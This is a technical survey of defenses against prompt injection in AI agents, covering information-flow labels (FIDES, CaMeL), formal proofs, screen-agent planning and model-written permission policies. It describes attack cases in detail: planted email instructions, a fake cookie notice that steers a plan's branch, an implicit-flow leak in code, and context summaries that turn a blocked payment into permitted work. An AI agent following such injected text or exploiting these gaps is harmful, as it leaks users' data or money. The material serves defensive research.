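| Recipients | {manager} | {attacker} |
| Trusted action | Fails | Fails |
| Permitted flow | Passes | Fails |
| Result if one policy is enough | **Allowed** | **Blocked** |

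Both calls have the same permitted readers because the planner had read both emails before it wrote either call. The software blocks the second call without recognizing the hidden instruction or determining why the planner made it.

Neither policy is enough alone. Permitted flow does not prevent prompt injection, so an attacker could still get the agent to send Dana's manager something pointless, but could not get data to anyone outside the data's permitted readers. Trusted action would let the agent send a secret to a new reader, but only when nothing untrusted had influenced the decision, in which case Costa and colleagues assume that the user intended the release.

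The join rule can also block legitimate tasks. In FIDES's tests, an email's permitted readers are its sender and recipients. If the attacker emails only Dana about Project X, only the two of them may read that email. Once the planner has read it along with the others, the intersection of permitted readers shrinks to {Dana}, and the software blocks the summary from being sent to her manager. A stranger could therefore disrupt the task with a single email, although no data would leak.

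The policies handle Bob's document sensibly if the recipient must be trusted. The address from the notes is untrusted, so trusted action fails, and the outcome depends on permitted flow. If Dana has already shared the document with Bob, the software sends an email to his real address but blocks one to the attacker. If she hasn't, it blocks both.

A policy's protection depends on which inputs it covers. When Costa and colleagues tested FIDES, their version of the trusted-action policy checked only the decision to make a call and ignored the labels on the call's inputs. In our example, Dana's own request leads to the email, so that version would have let the attacker's address through.

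### How FIDES hides and reveals data

The trouble in the Project X example began when the planner read the emails. FIDES avoids this where it can by putting data in variables, as Willison's split design does, but it hides only data that would make the planner's label more restrictive.

When a tool returns a result, FIDES checks the label on each part. If the label is no more restrictive than the conversation's current label, FIDES leaves that part visible to the planner. Otherwise, it stores the part under a variable name and shows the planner only the name. For an email, the planner might see a trusted timestamp, with variable names in place of the subject and body. The conversation stays trusted because nothing untrusted has entered it.

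The planner can pass a variable to a tool without opening it. FIDES then fills in the real content and its original label, so a single call can combine a trusted decision with an untrusted input. For the Project X summary, a policy could require the decision and the recipient to be trusted but accept an untrusted message. The quarantined model writes the summary, and the agent sends it to Dana's manager even if the attacker has also emailed Dana. The attacker might still make the summary wrong or empty.

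One of the researchers' test tasks shows how much a planner can do this way. The user asks the agent to find the Slack channel with the fewest messages and add Alice to it. The planner sees no channel names and no messages, only lists of variables. One list is empty, so the planner passes the variable for that channel's name to the tool that adds users. (An attacker who can post messages could still change which channel has the fewest.)

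Sometimes the planner needs information about the hidden data before it can continue. In FIDES, one way to get it is to open the variable, which reveals everything but makes the conversation untrusted, so the software will refuse many later calls. CaMeL's planner cannot do this because it finishes writing its program before the tools run.

The other way builds on the exception that Willison allowed, in which the quarantined model gives a restricted answer, for example on whether any email requests a meeting. A technique called constrained decoding allows the model to produce only text that fits a given format, here "true" or "false". FIDES records the format as part of the label and orders formats by how much information they can carry:

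yes-or-no ⊑ choice from a fixed list ⊑ free text.

A policy can then accept an untrusted yes-or-no answer where it would refuse untrusted free text. As with the sorted bug reports, a single answer gives the attacker very little influence. That influence grows if the planner asks many questions, since twenty yes-or-no answers have more than a million possible combinations. The researchers left constrained decoding out of their tests because most tasks did not need it.

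Garby and colleagues object that relaxations of this kind are hard to audit. An auditor can't tell from a single run whether an admitted answer was a harmless exception or a real leak.

### Leaks through the agent's choices

Suppose an agent reads Dana's salary, which is labeled secret, and then posts on a public page. If it posts the salary itself, the label stays attached to the number and the software can block the call. Information-flow researchers call this an explicit flow. In an implicit flow, the agent might instead post "1" if the salary is above some threshold and "0" if it isn't. Neither digit is labeled secret, because the programmer wrote both into the program, but a reader of the page still learns something about the salary from which digit the agent posted.

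FIDES guarantees a property called explicit secrecy, which covers only the first case. Take the exact steps an agent took in some run, and let *g* be their combined effect on stored data. Let *d*₁ and *d*₂ be two starting states that differ only in secret data, which we write *d*₁ ≈ *d*₂. Explicit secrecy requires that

if *d*₁ ≈ *d*₂, then *g*(*d*₁) ≈ *g*(*d*₂).

In other words, changing the secrets while keeping the steps fixed must not change anything public. An agent that posts the salary violates this rule, but one that posts "1" does not, because that step has the same public effect whatever the salary is. The definition does not cover what an observer learns from which steps the agent took. The FIDES model also leaves out side channels such as timing and the length of network messages.

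A stronger property, noninterference, requires that public results not depend on secrets at all. Costa and colleagues consider it too restrictive in practice, because an agent that had read anything secret could no longer do anything publicly visible. They point out that web browsers and a well-known privacy tool for phones also provide only explicit secrecy.

This seems a fair compromise for a single request, since leaking one bit rarely does serious harm. It is riskier for an agent that handles thousands of emails a day, because an attacker could ask a different yes-or-no question in each one.

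Dongol describes two modes in CaMeL. In normal mode, tags follow only the data. Strict mode tries to go further by also tagging values with the conditions that led to them, so a digit posted because of Dana's salary should count as secret.

Tracking conditions correctly is difficult, however. Garby and colleagues found a gap in CaMeL's interpreter that uses a pattern known since the 1970s. In outline, it looks like this:

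```
rich = True
tmp = True
if balance > threshold: tmp = False
if tmp: rich = False
if rich: send_email(attacker, "rich!")
```

Suppose the balance is above the threshold. The third line sets `tmp` to `False`, and the interpreter tags `tmp` as secret because the change depended on the balance. The condition on the fourth line is now false, so the program skips the assignment to `rich`. The interpreter tags a variable only when a line that changes it runs, so `rich` remains public. The last line sends the email, and the check finds nothing secret.

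If the balance is below the threshold, `tmp` stays `True`, the fourth line sets `rich` to `False`, and no email goes out. The attacker learns whether the balance is below the threshold by seeing whether the email arrives.

An attacker would have trouble exploiting this gap, because the privileged model writes the program before it receives any untrusted text and is unlikely to write one like this. The gap matters more as evidence that careful engineers can overlook a flow when they have no proof that their rules are complete.

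A second gap lies outside the interpreter, in the ordinary software that handles failed programs. It prompts the privileged model for a new program and runs it. Whether the policy blocked an attempt can depend on a secret, so each attempt may reveal one bit. Nothing tracks this information across attempts, so an attacker who could trigger enough retries could recover a whole secret. CaMeL censors error messages to reduce the problem, but this provides no formal guarantee.

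### What researchers have proved

The LLMbda calculus is an attempt to close such gaps by proof. It is a small programming language in which every value has a label and every operation has a rule for passing labels on. Programs can send prompts to a model, copy or clear a conversation, and run code that the model writes. A program creates a quarantined model by copying the conversation, clearing the copy and asking its question there. Programmers can choose whether to use this split, and the proof doesn't depend on it.

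To deal with skipped branches, the language stops a program that tries to change something public based on a secret. For example, a program might tell a model to remember that *x* is false and then, only if some secret is true, send a second message saying that *x* is true. The second message would make the public conversation depend on the secret, so the language stops the program. This rule also stops some harmless programs.

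The central theorem is a form of noninterference. Imagine running a program from two starting points that look identical to some observer. They might differ only in secrets, if the observer sees public data, or only in untrusted text, if the observer looks at trusted results. Models answer at random, so the theorem compares the probabilities of what the observer sees. If both runs always finish, these probabilities are identical. If not, they can differ because a stopped run may itself reveal something. The difference has a limit:

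difference ≤ (*p*₁ + *p*₂) / 2,

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the chances that each run fails to finish, and the difference is the usual statistical distance between two distributions. With chances of 10% and 20%, it is at most 15%.

A second theorem covers endorsement, the decision to treat a piece of untrusted data as trusted. Suppose an agent sorts an email into one of a few categories and endorses the category for use in the subject line of a reply. An attacker who wrote the email may now influence a trusted value. The theorem shows that endorsements still can't cause secrets to reach public outputs, whatever the attacker writes.

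Garby and colleagues checked their proofs by computer in the proof language Lean. They also proved that the interpreter that calls the model follows the rules of the calculus. But developers still have to label each data source correctly and put a check on each sensitive tool. The proofs also treat data sources as part of the program, not as outside services that change while the program runs.

Dongol's analysis from November 2026 examines what prompt injection adds to the leaks a task already involves. It compares an agent with a reference agent that has the same plan and the same checks but whose model never obeys untrusted text. An agent is "relatively secure" if it has no leaks that the reference agent lacks. An assistant meant to send Dana's calendar to anyone who asks for a meeting can pass this test, though it would fail noninterference.

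The analysis uses computer-checked proofs in Isabelle/HOL to apply this standard to small agents with a quarantined model. In each case below, the agent has Dana's private notes and an email from the attacker.

| Design | What the plan does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Split without tags | Has the quarantined model write a reply from the notes and the email, then sends it | Leaks, because the model can quote the notes |
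| Split with CaMeL-style tags | The same | Secure however the quarantined model behaves, but the honest reply is blocked too |
| Split with tags and a branch | Sends the attacker "1" or "0", depending on the quarantined model's answer | Leaks, although every message passes the tag check |

The second result shows both a strength and a drawback of tags. The proof covers any quarantined model, even one that tries to reveal the notes. But the reply counts as private even if it contains nothing from the notes, because they were among the model's inputs. A better plan here would give the quarantined model only the email. The reply would then be public under the same rules, and the agent could send it.

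A blocked request can still leak data if the attacker can see its contents, perhaps in an error message, and the tagged design is then no longer secure. Revealing only which tool the agent tried to use does no harm in this case.

The third design satisfies explicit secrecy, the property FIDES guarantees, but still leaks a bit of the notes. Dongol models CaMeL's normal mode here and leaves the strict mode, which is meant to prevent such leaks, to future work.

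The analysis also supports a strict form of the trusted-action policy, in which software removes every tool that an injected instruction could call as soon as the agent first reads untrusted text, and does not restore those tools during that conversation. Dongol proves that any fixed plan is relatively secure under this policy against an attacker who sees the content and order of messages but not their timing. The proof assumes that each injected instruction triggers a single tool call, and that the model does not use secrets to decide when to obey. The agent also loses those tools for its own work, but this does not affect the security result, which would hold even for an agent that could do nothing.

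### How far a label resembles an origin

A label protects Dana in the same way as an origin does, in that an attacker can't change either one by writing a more convincing page or email. A browser writes the origin into the record of a login, and an agent's software writes the label when a tool returns data. Even if a quarantined model treats everything in the notes as true, it can't make `address` trusted.

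A data label has to last much longer than an origin, which describes one page at one moment and isn't needed after login. An agent copies, combines and rewrites data, and the label has to survive each step. Garby and colleagues found that when a program inserted an untrusted value into a longer piece of text, CaMeL's interpreter treated the result as trusted. Ordinary programs routinely insert values into text, for instance to put a name into a greeting.

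In phishing-resistant authentication, an altered origin makes the login fail, but losing a data label causes no error. In the LLMbda calculus, a value with no label counts as trusted and public, so if a developer forgets to label a source, its data passes every check. A system could instead treat unlabeled data as untrusted and secret, which would be safer but would block more legitimate work.

Models also make overly restrictive labels likely. FIDES labels an answer with the join of the labels on everything the model read, so a harmless sentence can get a label that blocks it. Costa and colleagues cite Siddiqui and colleagues, who look for the parts of the input that influenced an answer, then regenerate the answer from those parts alone. The new answer is usually about as useful and can have a less restrictive label.

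The biggest difference is that a browser can tell bank.com from bamk.com by comparing domain names, but a source label can't distinguish Bob's real address from the attacker's, because both would come from the same notes. To allow only Bob's, the software needs a second record, such as Dana's list of known addresses or the list of people who may read the document. Checking a recipient against one of those lists is the closest an agent comes to the browser's comparison of domain names, provided the attacker can't edit the list.

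## Tasks whose next step depends on untrusted content

Dana's browser checks at every login whether the page's domain matches her passkey, but her agent gets a different task each time, and she often wants its actions to depend on what it reads. If she asks it to deal with this morning's email, the right actions depend on what the emails say, and an attacker may have written one of them.

### Data-independent and data-dependent tasks

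Costa and colleagues define the difference precisely. Let *D* be the set of states in which the agent might find the user's data, such as every possible inbox. For each state *d*, let *S*(*d*) be the set of action sequences that would complete the task, where a sequence consists of tool calls and a final reply. A task is data-independent if at least one sequence works in every state:

⋂ *S*(*d*) ≠ ∅, over all *d* in *D*.

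Otherwise the task is data-dependent.

"Send my top three emails to Alice on Slack" is a data-independent task. The agent fetches three emails and sends a message, and it can pass the emails' contents in a variable, so the same two calls are right whatever the emails contain. "Do the tasks in my to-do list" is data-dependent because the list's contents determine which tools the agent needs, such as the calendar for a dentist's appointment or the bank for the plumber's bill.

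A system that strictly separates planning from reading can't complete the to-do list, because the planning model never sees the list and can't adjust its plan to the contents. By definition, no single plan works in every case of a data-dependent task, so the planner will fail in some cases. A more capable model would fail too, because it would lack the same information.

Some data-dependent tasks need very little information from the untrusted content. Suppose Dana asks her agent to check her top three emails for a meeting request and, if there is one, add it to her calendar. FIDES can show the planner a yes-or-no answer, then use a second query to put the date and participants into a variable for the calendar tool. Jacob and colleagues also let whole numbers reach the planner, arguing that a number can't express an instruction. CaMeL's planner can handle the meeting by writing an "if" into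 its program. The practical test is whether the planner can list the possible next steps in advance.

| Dana's request | What depends on untrusted content | What a split agent can do |
|---|---|---|
| "Send Bob the document he asked for" | Values, such as Bob's address | Complete it with fixed steps |
| "If anyone wants a meeting, add it to my calendar" | Which of two prepared branches runs | Complete it, if a yes-or-no answer can select the branch |
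| "Do the tasks in my to-do list" | The steps themselves | Not complete it, unless someone decides to trust the list |

In *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm*, Chow, Zhu and colleagues (2026) describe a similar request, in which a user tells an agent to find an email from the boss and do whatever it says. They consider such tasks incompatible with the restrictions that security requires.

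Detection also works worst on these requests. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) sorted the tasks in AgentDojo, a widely used prompt injection benchmark, by how much each request left open. With no defense, a standard attack on the small model GPT-4o-mini succeeded 87.5% of the time on requests that left the action itself to outside content, compared with 63.9% and 43.3% on the two more specific groups. Three filters reduced these rates sharply, but adapted attacks still succeeded around half the time against each filter on the most open requests. Newer models resist the standard attack much better. With no defense, it succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5 only 0.3% of the time.

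Filters work poorly here because an entry in a to-do list is supposed to look like an instruction, so an attacker who can add one doesn't need to write anything unusual. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026) tests this with pairs of professional emails that differ in only one clause. Classifiers scored between 0.43 and 0.59 at telling the paired emails apart, where guessing scores 0.5.

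### A plan written before seeing the screen

The split seems unworkable for an agent that operates a computer through its screen. The agent takes a screenshot, decides where to click and then looks again, so every action depends on what it has just seen. Any screenshot of a web page may contain text from an attacker.

Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) nevertheless made the split work for such agents. They noticed that although screens vary widely, a planner can predict the situations that matter at each step, such as whether a browser is open or a cookie notice covers the page. Their planning model therefore writes a complete program, with a branch for each predicted situation, before any model processes the screen.

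The program repeats three stages. First, a quarantined model that can read images describes the screen. Next, a quarantined model compares the description with a condition that the planner wrote in advance, such as "a cookie notice is visible", and returns a fixed verdict, essentially yes or no. Finally, ordinary software uses the verdict to choose a branch, and the program clicks or types. The quarantined model supplies the coordinates of each click, much as it supplied Bob's address in the earlier example.

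In one test, the user asks the agent to browse a natural products database while drugs.com is open. The planner doesn't know which site, if any, is open. Its program first checks whether the screen shows a website, the desktop or an empty search page, and has a branch for each. It tries several descriptions of the button that dismisses a cookie notice. It then looks for the site's own search box, and searches the wider web if the site's results seem irrelevant.

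This produces much longer plans than agents need when they work through named tools. The table gives averages per plan.

| | AgentDojo tasks | Screen tasks, basic planner | Screen tasks, full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls | 4.9 | 19.8 | 41.1 |
| Branches | 3.7 | 11.3 | 39.7 |
| Lines of code | 51.8 | 71.6 | 213.3 |

About half the steps in a plan are fallbacks that go unused in a given run, but the agent needs them. Within three attempts, the basic planner succeeded on 18% of a set of 60 tasks, and the full method succeeded on 58%.

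The researchers tested the agent on OSWorld, a benchmark of 369 tasks in programs such as Chrome and LibreOffice. They report that it keeps up to 57% of frontier models' performance and improves smaller models' performance by up to 19%. Both figures depend on giving the secured agent extra attempts.

Of 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had solved in one attempt without the defense, the secured agent solved 57% with five attempts at each and 28% with one. Claude had a limit of 15 steps per task, which probably explains why it scored 37.7% on the whole benchmark instead of its published 58.1%.

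The 19% is a relative gain for UI-TARS, a small open model. Its score rose from 24.4% to 29.0%, but the secured version had three attempts and the original had one. With one attempt each, the secured version solved 51 of the 339 automatically scorable tasks and the original solved 60. The secured version also had a frontier model planning for it.

Counting the best of several attempts makes sense only if someone can tell which attempt succeeded and the failed ones do no damage. An agent can make five attempts at changing a font but not at paying a bill, so the single-attempt figures are a better guide to how much the defense reduces performance.

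These results will probably improve with newer planners. Three different screen-reading models gave nearly the same results on the set of 60 tasks, while changing the planner made a large difference. On a smaller set of 17 tasks, the number solved ranged from 4 to 12 depending on the planner. All the planners date from 2025 or earlier, and current models should foresee more situations when they plan.

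The method also works with FIDES, which consults the planner before every step. The researchers had to relax FIDES so that the planner could read the yes-or-no verdicts. They capped each task at 70 calls and each stored result at five uses to limit what the planner could learn from repeated questions. Compared with the undefended agent, the FIDES version used almost 30 times as many tokens and the CaMeL version used about twice as many.

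### Branch steering

In an attack that Foerster and colleagues call branch steering, the attacker makes something on the screen look like a situation the agent's plan provides for. The agent then follows the branch written for that situation, so every step it takes comes from its approved plan.

In one demonstration, an advertisement imitated a cookie notice. Most browsing plans include a step that accepts cookies, so the agent clicked on the advertisement, which opened a site the attacker controlled. The agent's software has no record to check the notice against, whereas a browser can check bamk.com against the domain registered for a credential.

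The harm an attacker can do this way depends on what the plan already contains.

| Attacker's aim | Steps the plan must contain | Deceptions needed |
|---|---|---|
| Send the agent to another site, or make the task fail | A routine step, such as closing a cookie notice | One |
| Transfer money or submit a form | The transfer or submission, on a service where the agent is logged in | At least two that fit together, such as a false recipient and a false "confirm" button |
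| Steal data | One step that reads data and a later one that sends it | One for each of the two steps |
| Run an action the plan doesn't contain | None would help | Impossible if the split holds |

This is a considerable improvement on an ordinary agent, which an attacker might redirect from reading the news to emptying a bank account. Serious attacks now work only on tasks that already involve money or private data, but these are the tasks that most need protection.

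CaMeL's policy checks where an email's recipient came from, but a similar policy is hard to write for a click, which specifies only two coordinates. The same click could log in, delete data or open a malicious site, depending on what is at those coordinates. Labeling the data as trusted or untrusted doesn't solve this, because the model chooses the coordinates by looking at an untrusted screen. A policy that required trusted inputs would therefore block practically every click.

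Foerster and colleagues left out such policies and tried two redundancy checks instead. One had another model compare the chosen location with the page's underlying structure, where an advertisement may carry a label. The other added a model that also examined the screenshot. On two versions of the fake cookie notice, the structural check detected six out of ten attacks and the combined check detected five. On 17 harmless tasks, the structural check raised four false alarms and the combined check raised three, mostly because they misclassified real cookie notices as fake. In a separate attack, small changes to the pixels of an advertisement led the agent to click the wrong link, and neither check detected it.

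These checks are detection defenses, because a model still has to recognize a fake button even though the split removed the need to recognize instructions. The researchers found that broadening the checks caught more kinds of attack but also blocked more legitimate work.

A different approach replaces clicks with operations whose meaning is known in advance. *Web Agents Should Adopt the Compile-and-Execute Paradigm* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2026) proposes that each website have a documented set of operations, such as "add to cart". A planner could then write a program without seeing any pages, and a policy could apply to each operation.

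Chow and colleagues built an agent of this kind, called Baya. It completed 77.8% of 581 tasks from WebArena Verified, a benchmark of realistic websites. An ordinary agent that used both a browser and website interfaces completed 66.7%, and one that used only a browser completed 55.1%. On a separate security benchmark, no attack took control of Baya, while attacks on the two ordinary agents succeeded 16.2% and 25.5% of the time. Baya was slower, taking about five and a half minutes per task, while the ordinary agents took a minute and a half or less.

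Baya's higher completion rate suggests that a fixed plan doesn't have to make an agent less useful, but the researchers first had to write the set of operations for each website by hand and fill gaps with browser scripts. Documentation was often unreliable. For instance, one shop's interface listed product options as not required, but an order for clothing failed without a size and color. Someone would also have to update the operations whenever a site changed.

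### Harm that needs no forbidden action

Baya prevents control-flow hijacking, in which an attacker makes the agent do something outside its task. Its designers distinguish this from outcome manipulation, which Baya does not prevent. In outcome manipulation, the agent does its task, but the attacker changes the result, for example by getting it to buy a counterfeit instead of the real product.

Untrusted text can still greatly affect the result of a fixed plan. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of an agent that emails today's schedule to the user's boss. Text planted in a calendar entry can't add a tool call or change the recipient, but it can change the entire content of the email.

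An attack can also succeed by changing only what the assistant tells the user. In one AgentDojo attack, planted text makes a travel assistant say that a certain place is gorgeous and well worth visiting. Costa and colleagues say that FIDES doesn't prevent this, because the attack neither changes the plan nor leaks private data. They suggest that the interface could label the text as untrusted. But nearly every summary of outside email or hotel reviews would carry the same label, and people would probably learn to ignore it. The system could instead use only trusted sources, but then a traveler would get no hotel reviews.

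If Dana books a bad hotel on her agent's advice, no check fails, just as none failed when she paid the fake invoice through the real bank's website. But the agent's summary is harder for her to check than an invoice. She can phone the supplier about an invoice, but she asked for the summary so that she wouldn't have to read the emails, and she may never see anything that contradicts it.

Piet and colleagues don't try to prevent attacks that would mislead a person just as easily. For example, if a user asks for the best noise-canceling headphones under $200, fake praise for the second-best pair is ordinary deception that also fools human shoppers. The researchers do want to prevent attacks on the agent, such as a review of a $2,000 pair containing an instruction to ignore the budget.

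A program written in advance can enforce the budget, because ordinary code compares each price with 200 and no review can change the comparison. The attacker's influence shrinks as the program decides more from facts such as prices, which reviewers can't edit. But if the user wants to know which pair is most comfortable, a model has to read the reviews, and whoever writes them can affect its answer.

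### How many tasks fit a plan made in advance

Defenders of the split reply that the steps of many useful tasks don't depend on untrusted content, or depend only on a narrow answer from it. Several research groups have tested this by sorting benchmark tasks by hand.

Costa and colleagues classified about 20 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks as data-dependent. The share was 5% for office work and 10% for travel, but about 43% for Slack and 44% for banking, where many tasks require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions. In *AgentDyn*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) counted only six AgentDojo tasks that need planning along the way. Different definitions probably account for much of the gap, since Costa and colleagues count any task whose steps vary with the data, even if one yes-or-no answer would determine those steps.

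Web tasks look even better suited to fixed programs. Piet and colleagues concluded that a fixed program could complete every task in WebArena, the benchmark from which WebArena Verified derives. The program could run without a model for 81% of the tasks, and for the rest would need one only to interpret text, such as when summarizing reviews. The analysis was theoretical and assumes that every website offers a complete set of operations, which few do.

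An agent may also be able to use a page without reading its untrusted text. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (2026) describes a system that replaces this text with labeled placeholders, so the agent can see that a page has a comment but not what the comment says. Its designers observe that most web tasks don't require reading the masked text. In Chow and colleagues' tests on the code-sharing site GitLab, an agent with masking completed 75.3% of tasks, and no attack succeeded.

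Benchmarks may overstate how often a fixed plan is enough, because their designers need tasks whose results software can check, and this favors precise requests. Li and colleagues built AgentDyn to correct the imbalance. All 60 of its tasks require the agent to revise its plan, and each includes a helpful third-party instruction, such as a notice on a checkout page that shoppers must log in first.

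CaMeL completed none of these tasks with any of the four models in the main comparison. Without a defense, the three commercial models completed between 52% and 60%. No attack on CaMeL succeeded, but that means little because the agent completed no tasks. DRIFT, a defense that allows changes to the plan if a model approves them, completed between 30% and 37% with the same three models, and attacks succeeded about 1% to 3% of the time. Its security depends partly on the approving model's judgment. When Ma and colleagues adapted their attacks to DRIFT on AgentDojo, the success rate more than doubled on each of the three models in their main tests but stayed below 10%.

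Li and colleagues chose tasks that a fixed plan can't handle, so CaMeL's result of zero doesn't measure how often people ask for such tasks. The other counts don't measure this either, because researchers wrote all the tasks. Ma and colleagues believe real users tend to leave details open, which seems likely, but they didn't measure it.

Piet and colleagues recommend a fixed plan by default, with planning along the way only for tasks that need it. This seems the right policy even if the benchmarks are too optimistic, because it limits the riskier method to requests that require it. Better planners should also reduce the number of those requests by including branches for foreseeable events, such as a checkout page that requires a login. Some requests will still need planning along the way, because no planner can write a branch for every entry that might appear in Dana's to-do list.

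## Who sets the labels, writes the policies and approves exceptions

Dana's agent can work through her to-do list only if someone decides to trust the list. Structural defenses are supposed to avoid this kind of judgment about text an attacker may have written. Ordinary software can check every tool call the same way, but someone still has to label the data, write the policy, and decide what happens when the policy blocks something useful.

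### Deciding what to trust

A browser gets a page's origin from the connection that delivered the page. An agent's software has no comparable way to tell whether an inbox or shared document is trustworthy, so a developer usually decides. Narisetty and colleagues found that every system they reviewed under-specified this step, and they expect real deployments to fail there.

Microsoft's *Information-flow control* describes how GitHub chose to assign labels. When an agent fetches files or issues through GitHub's server for agents, the server can label anything from a public repository "public" and "untrusted", and anything from a private one "private" and "trusted". This prevents a known attack in which a stranger's post in a public project gets an agent to copy data out of a private one. But the rule works only if everyone who can write to a private repository is honest and copies in nothing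 hostile. If an employee pastes a customer's bug report into a private issue, the server would label the report "trusted".

Trusting more data can also lead to better policies. *Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025) presents Conseca, a Google research system in which a model writes a new policy for each task. The developer chooses what the model may read besides the user's request. If the developer trusts the email addresses in a user's mailbox, the model can limit recipients to one team's address instead of allowing everyone at the company. However, an email address can be long enough to contain an instruction. The prototype also trusts file names, which would be risky if outsiders can send attachments that keep their names.

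Most designs trust any text the user pastes into a request, even if it's hostile, but the prototype by Zheng and colleagues treats a pasted document as ambiguous and doesn't let it determine things like the destination of a report. This works only if the software can identify which part of a message the user pasted. That is easy for an attached file but hard for text in a chat box.

### Missing labels

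Developers also forget to add labels. Microsoft includes a version of FIDES in its Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents. When the feature launched in May, Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) said the software would treat output from an unlabeled tool as trusted and public, and asked developers whether they wanted a stricter default. Microsoft's later documentation gives the default as untrusted and public.

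The new default is safer, but it still treats unlabeled data as public. If a developer forgets to label a tool that reads salary records, a rule that keeps private data from leaving the company won't stop those records. Making unlabeled data private by default would close this gap. The documentation also says that content with no label counts as trusted, on the assumption that it came from the developer.

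### When a summary replaces the conversation

Software can also mislabel who wrote a piece of text. A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, so when a session gets too long, many agents have a model summarize the earlier part and continue from the summary, a process called compaction. *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (Fei, Fei and colleagues, 2026) reports on 1,108 automatic compactions in two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Every time, the software inserted the summary as a user message, even though a model had written it and it could contain text from any document the agent had read.

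This matters for systems that base an agent's permissions on the user's request, such as Progent, in which a model writes the policy. In one of the researchers' examples, a user asks a banking agent about spending in March, and a transaction record contains an instruction to pay the attacker. Progent blocks the payment because the user only asked a question. The summary then lists the blocked payment as unfinished work. Progent treats the summary as the user's request and writes a new policy that permits the payment.

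Models from leading developers usually mark such instructions as suspicious when they write a summary. In one set of tests, they did so in 219 of the 220 summaries that kept the attacker's account or address. They rarely mark false data. In another test, a user gave the agent a landlord's account number and asked what a notice said. The notice contained the attacker's account number but no instruction. After compaction, the user asked the agent to pay the rent. Policies based on the summary allowed payment to the attacker's account in 290 of 320 cases, while policies based on the user's own words never did. A stronger policy-writing model reduced the share of summary-based policies that allowed the payment from 91% to 59%.

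A better summary can't fully solve this. Fei and colleagues prove a limit for any system that sees only text, with no separate record of who wrote it. Let *p*₁ be the chance that the system accepts a value from a genuine record, and *p*₂ the chance that it accepts one from a forgery. Then

*p*₁ − *p*₂ ≤ *d*,

where *d* is the statistical distance between what the system reads in the two cases. If the attacker copies the style of genuine records perfectly, *d* is zero, and the system accepts forgeries exactly as often as genuine records.

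The researchers' fix gives the agent and the policy writer different inputs. The agent still reads the summary, but the policy writer receives only the user's messages, each of which the software tags with a cryptographic code on arrival. If a message is missing, altered or out of order, the agent gets no permissions. In 40 attacked sessions with this fix, no attack succeeded while the agent read the summary. OpenAI made a simpler change in October 2026, so the model that reviews Codex's actions no longer treats summaries as the user's words. Neither fix can detect a fake account number if the user asks the agent to follow whatever the notice says.

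Progent normally writes its policy once per session, before any compaction, which would also avoid the problem. But a policy written for Dana's first request often doesn't fit her second. The agent completed the second task in 7 of 60 sessions with a fixed policy, compared with 41 of 60 when Progent wrote a new policy for each request.

An agent's memory carries the same risk. Some agents can edit a file of project instructions that their software loads as a user message in the next session. If an attacker got text into that file, the software would present it to the model as the user's words from then on.

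### Policies written by hand

Even correct labels have no effect until a policy uses them. Willison quotes the CaMeL paper as saying that users have to specify and maintain security policies. That requirement makes him "deeply nervous", because he still finds Amazon's permission system hard to understand after two decades of work on application security.

An expert can write good rules for a single tool. Microsoft gives an example for a tool that posts messages in its Teams chat service:

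1. If nothing untrusted influenced the call, allow it.
2. Otherwise, look up the members of the channel. If all of them may already read the content, allow it.
3. If some of them may not, name those people and ask the user.

The rule stays correct when people join or leave the channel because the software checks membership each time. But each tool needs its own rule, a description of its output, and code that passes labels from its inputs to its results.

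Rules written in advance also can't fit every task. Deleting email is reasonable when Dana asks for a cleanup and alarming when she asks for a summary. Tsai and Bagdasarian compared fixed rules with Conseca on 20 office tasks. With no policy, their agent completed 14.0 tasks on average. A strict policy that prevented all changes reduced this to zero. With a loose policy that allowed everything except deletion, the agent completed 12.2 but still forwarded emails when it shouldn't have. With Conseca, it completed 12.0 and the improper forwarding was blocked. These early results come from one small test with an older model, but they show why researchers want policies that change with the task.

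### Policies written by a model

Conseca's model reads the request and the trusted context, then writes a policy that lists the permitted actions and the reason for each. If Alice asks her agent to answer urgent work emails, the policy might allow the agent to send mail only from her account, only to addresses at her company, and only with "urgent" in the subject. The policy might forbid deletion because the task doesn't require it. Ordinary software then enforces these rules.

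An attacker can't influence this policy by sending an email, because the model never reads the email. The model can still make mistakes, though. A rule that only requires an address to contain "@work.com" would also accept eve@work.com.attacker.net, the kind of lookalike that fools people. Developers can have the user or an expert check the policy, using the written reasons as a guide, but the user then has to read rules before every task.

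Conseca also has trouble with requests like "carry out the tasks requested in my manager's email". The model can't read the email, so it has to guess which actions to allow. In the test, an employee's email asked the agent to forward all messages about urgent security problems. Conseca blocked the forwarding in every task except one, where the user had asked the agent to perform the tasks in urgent emails.

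Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, let the policy change as the agent learns more. Let *A*(*P*) be the set of all tool calls that policy *P* allows. After a tool returns a result, the model may propose a new policy *P*′. A solver, which is a program that settles logical questions exactly, checks whether

*A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*).

Progent applies a new policy automatically if it allows nothing that the old one didn't. Any other new policy is an expansion and needs approval. The agent's permissions therefore can't grow without approval, even if an attacker has deceived the model that writes the policies.

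Suppose Dana asks her agent to do what her manager's latest email says. In an example adapted from Shi and colleagues, the policy might develop like this:

1. From Dana's request, the model allows only a search for the manager's email.
2. The email asks for a summary of Dana's recent messages, posted to the manager on Slack. The model proposes adding tools for reading mail and posting on Slack. This is an expansion, so it needs approval.
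3. The agent looks up the manager's Slack account, and the model limits posts to that account. Progent applies this change automatically.
4. One of Dana's recent messages contains a planted instruction to forward her inbox. If the model falls for it and proposes adding a tool for sending email, that is another expansion and needs approval.

The solver can't distinguish step 2 from step 4, because in both cases an email led the model to request more permissions. Whoever approves expansions has to tell the manager's instruction from the attacker's. Developers can have Progent refuse all expansions, but then the agent can't do what the manager asked.

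Progent at least makes such decisions rare, since only 6% of its policy updates on AgentDojo needed approval. Human review of every policy stopped all the attacks in that benchmark, though people who know they are taking part in a security test are probably more careful than ordinary users. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) criticizes Progent's model-written updates for relying on careful prompting and proposes that a separate, isolated model evaluate them. That would make an attack harder, but a model would still be making the judgment.

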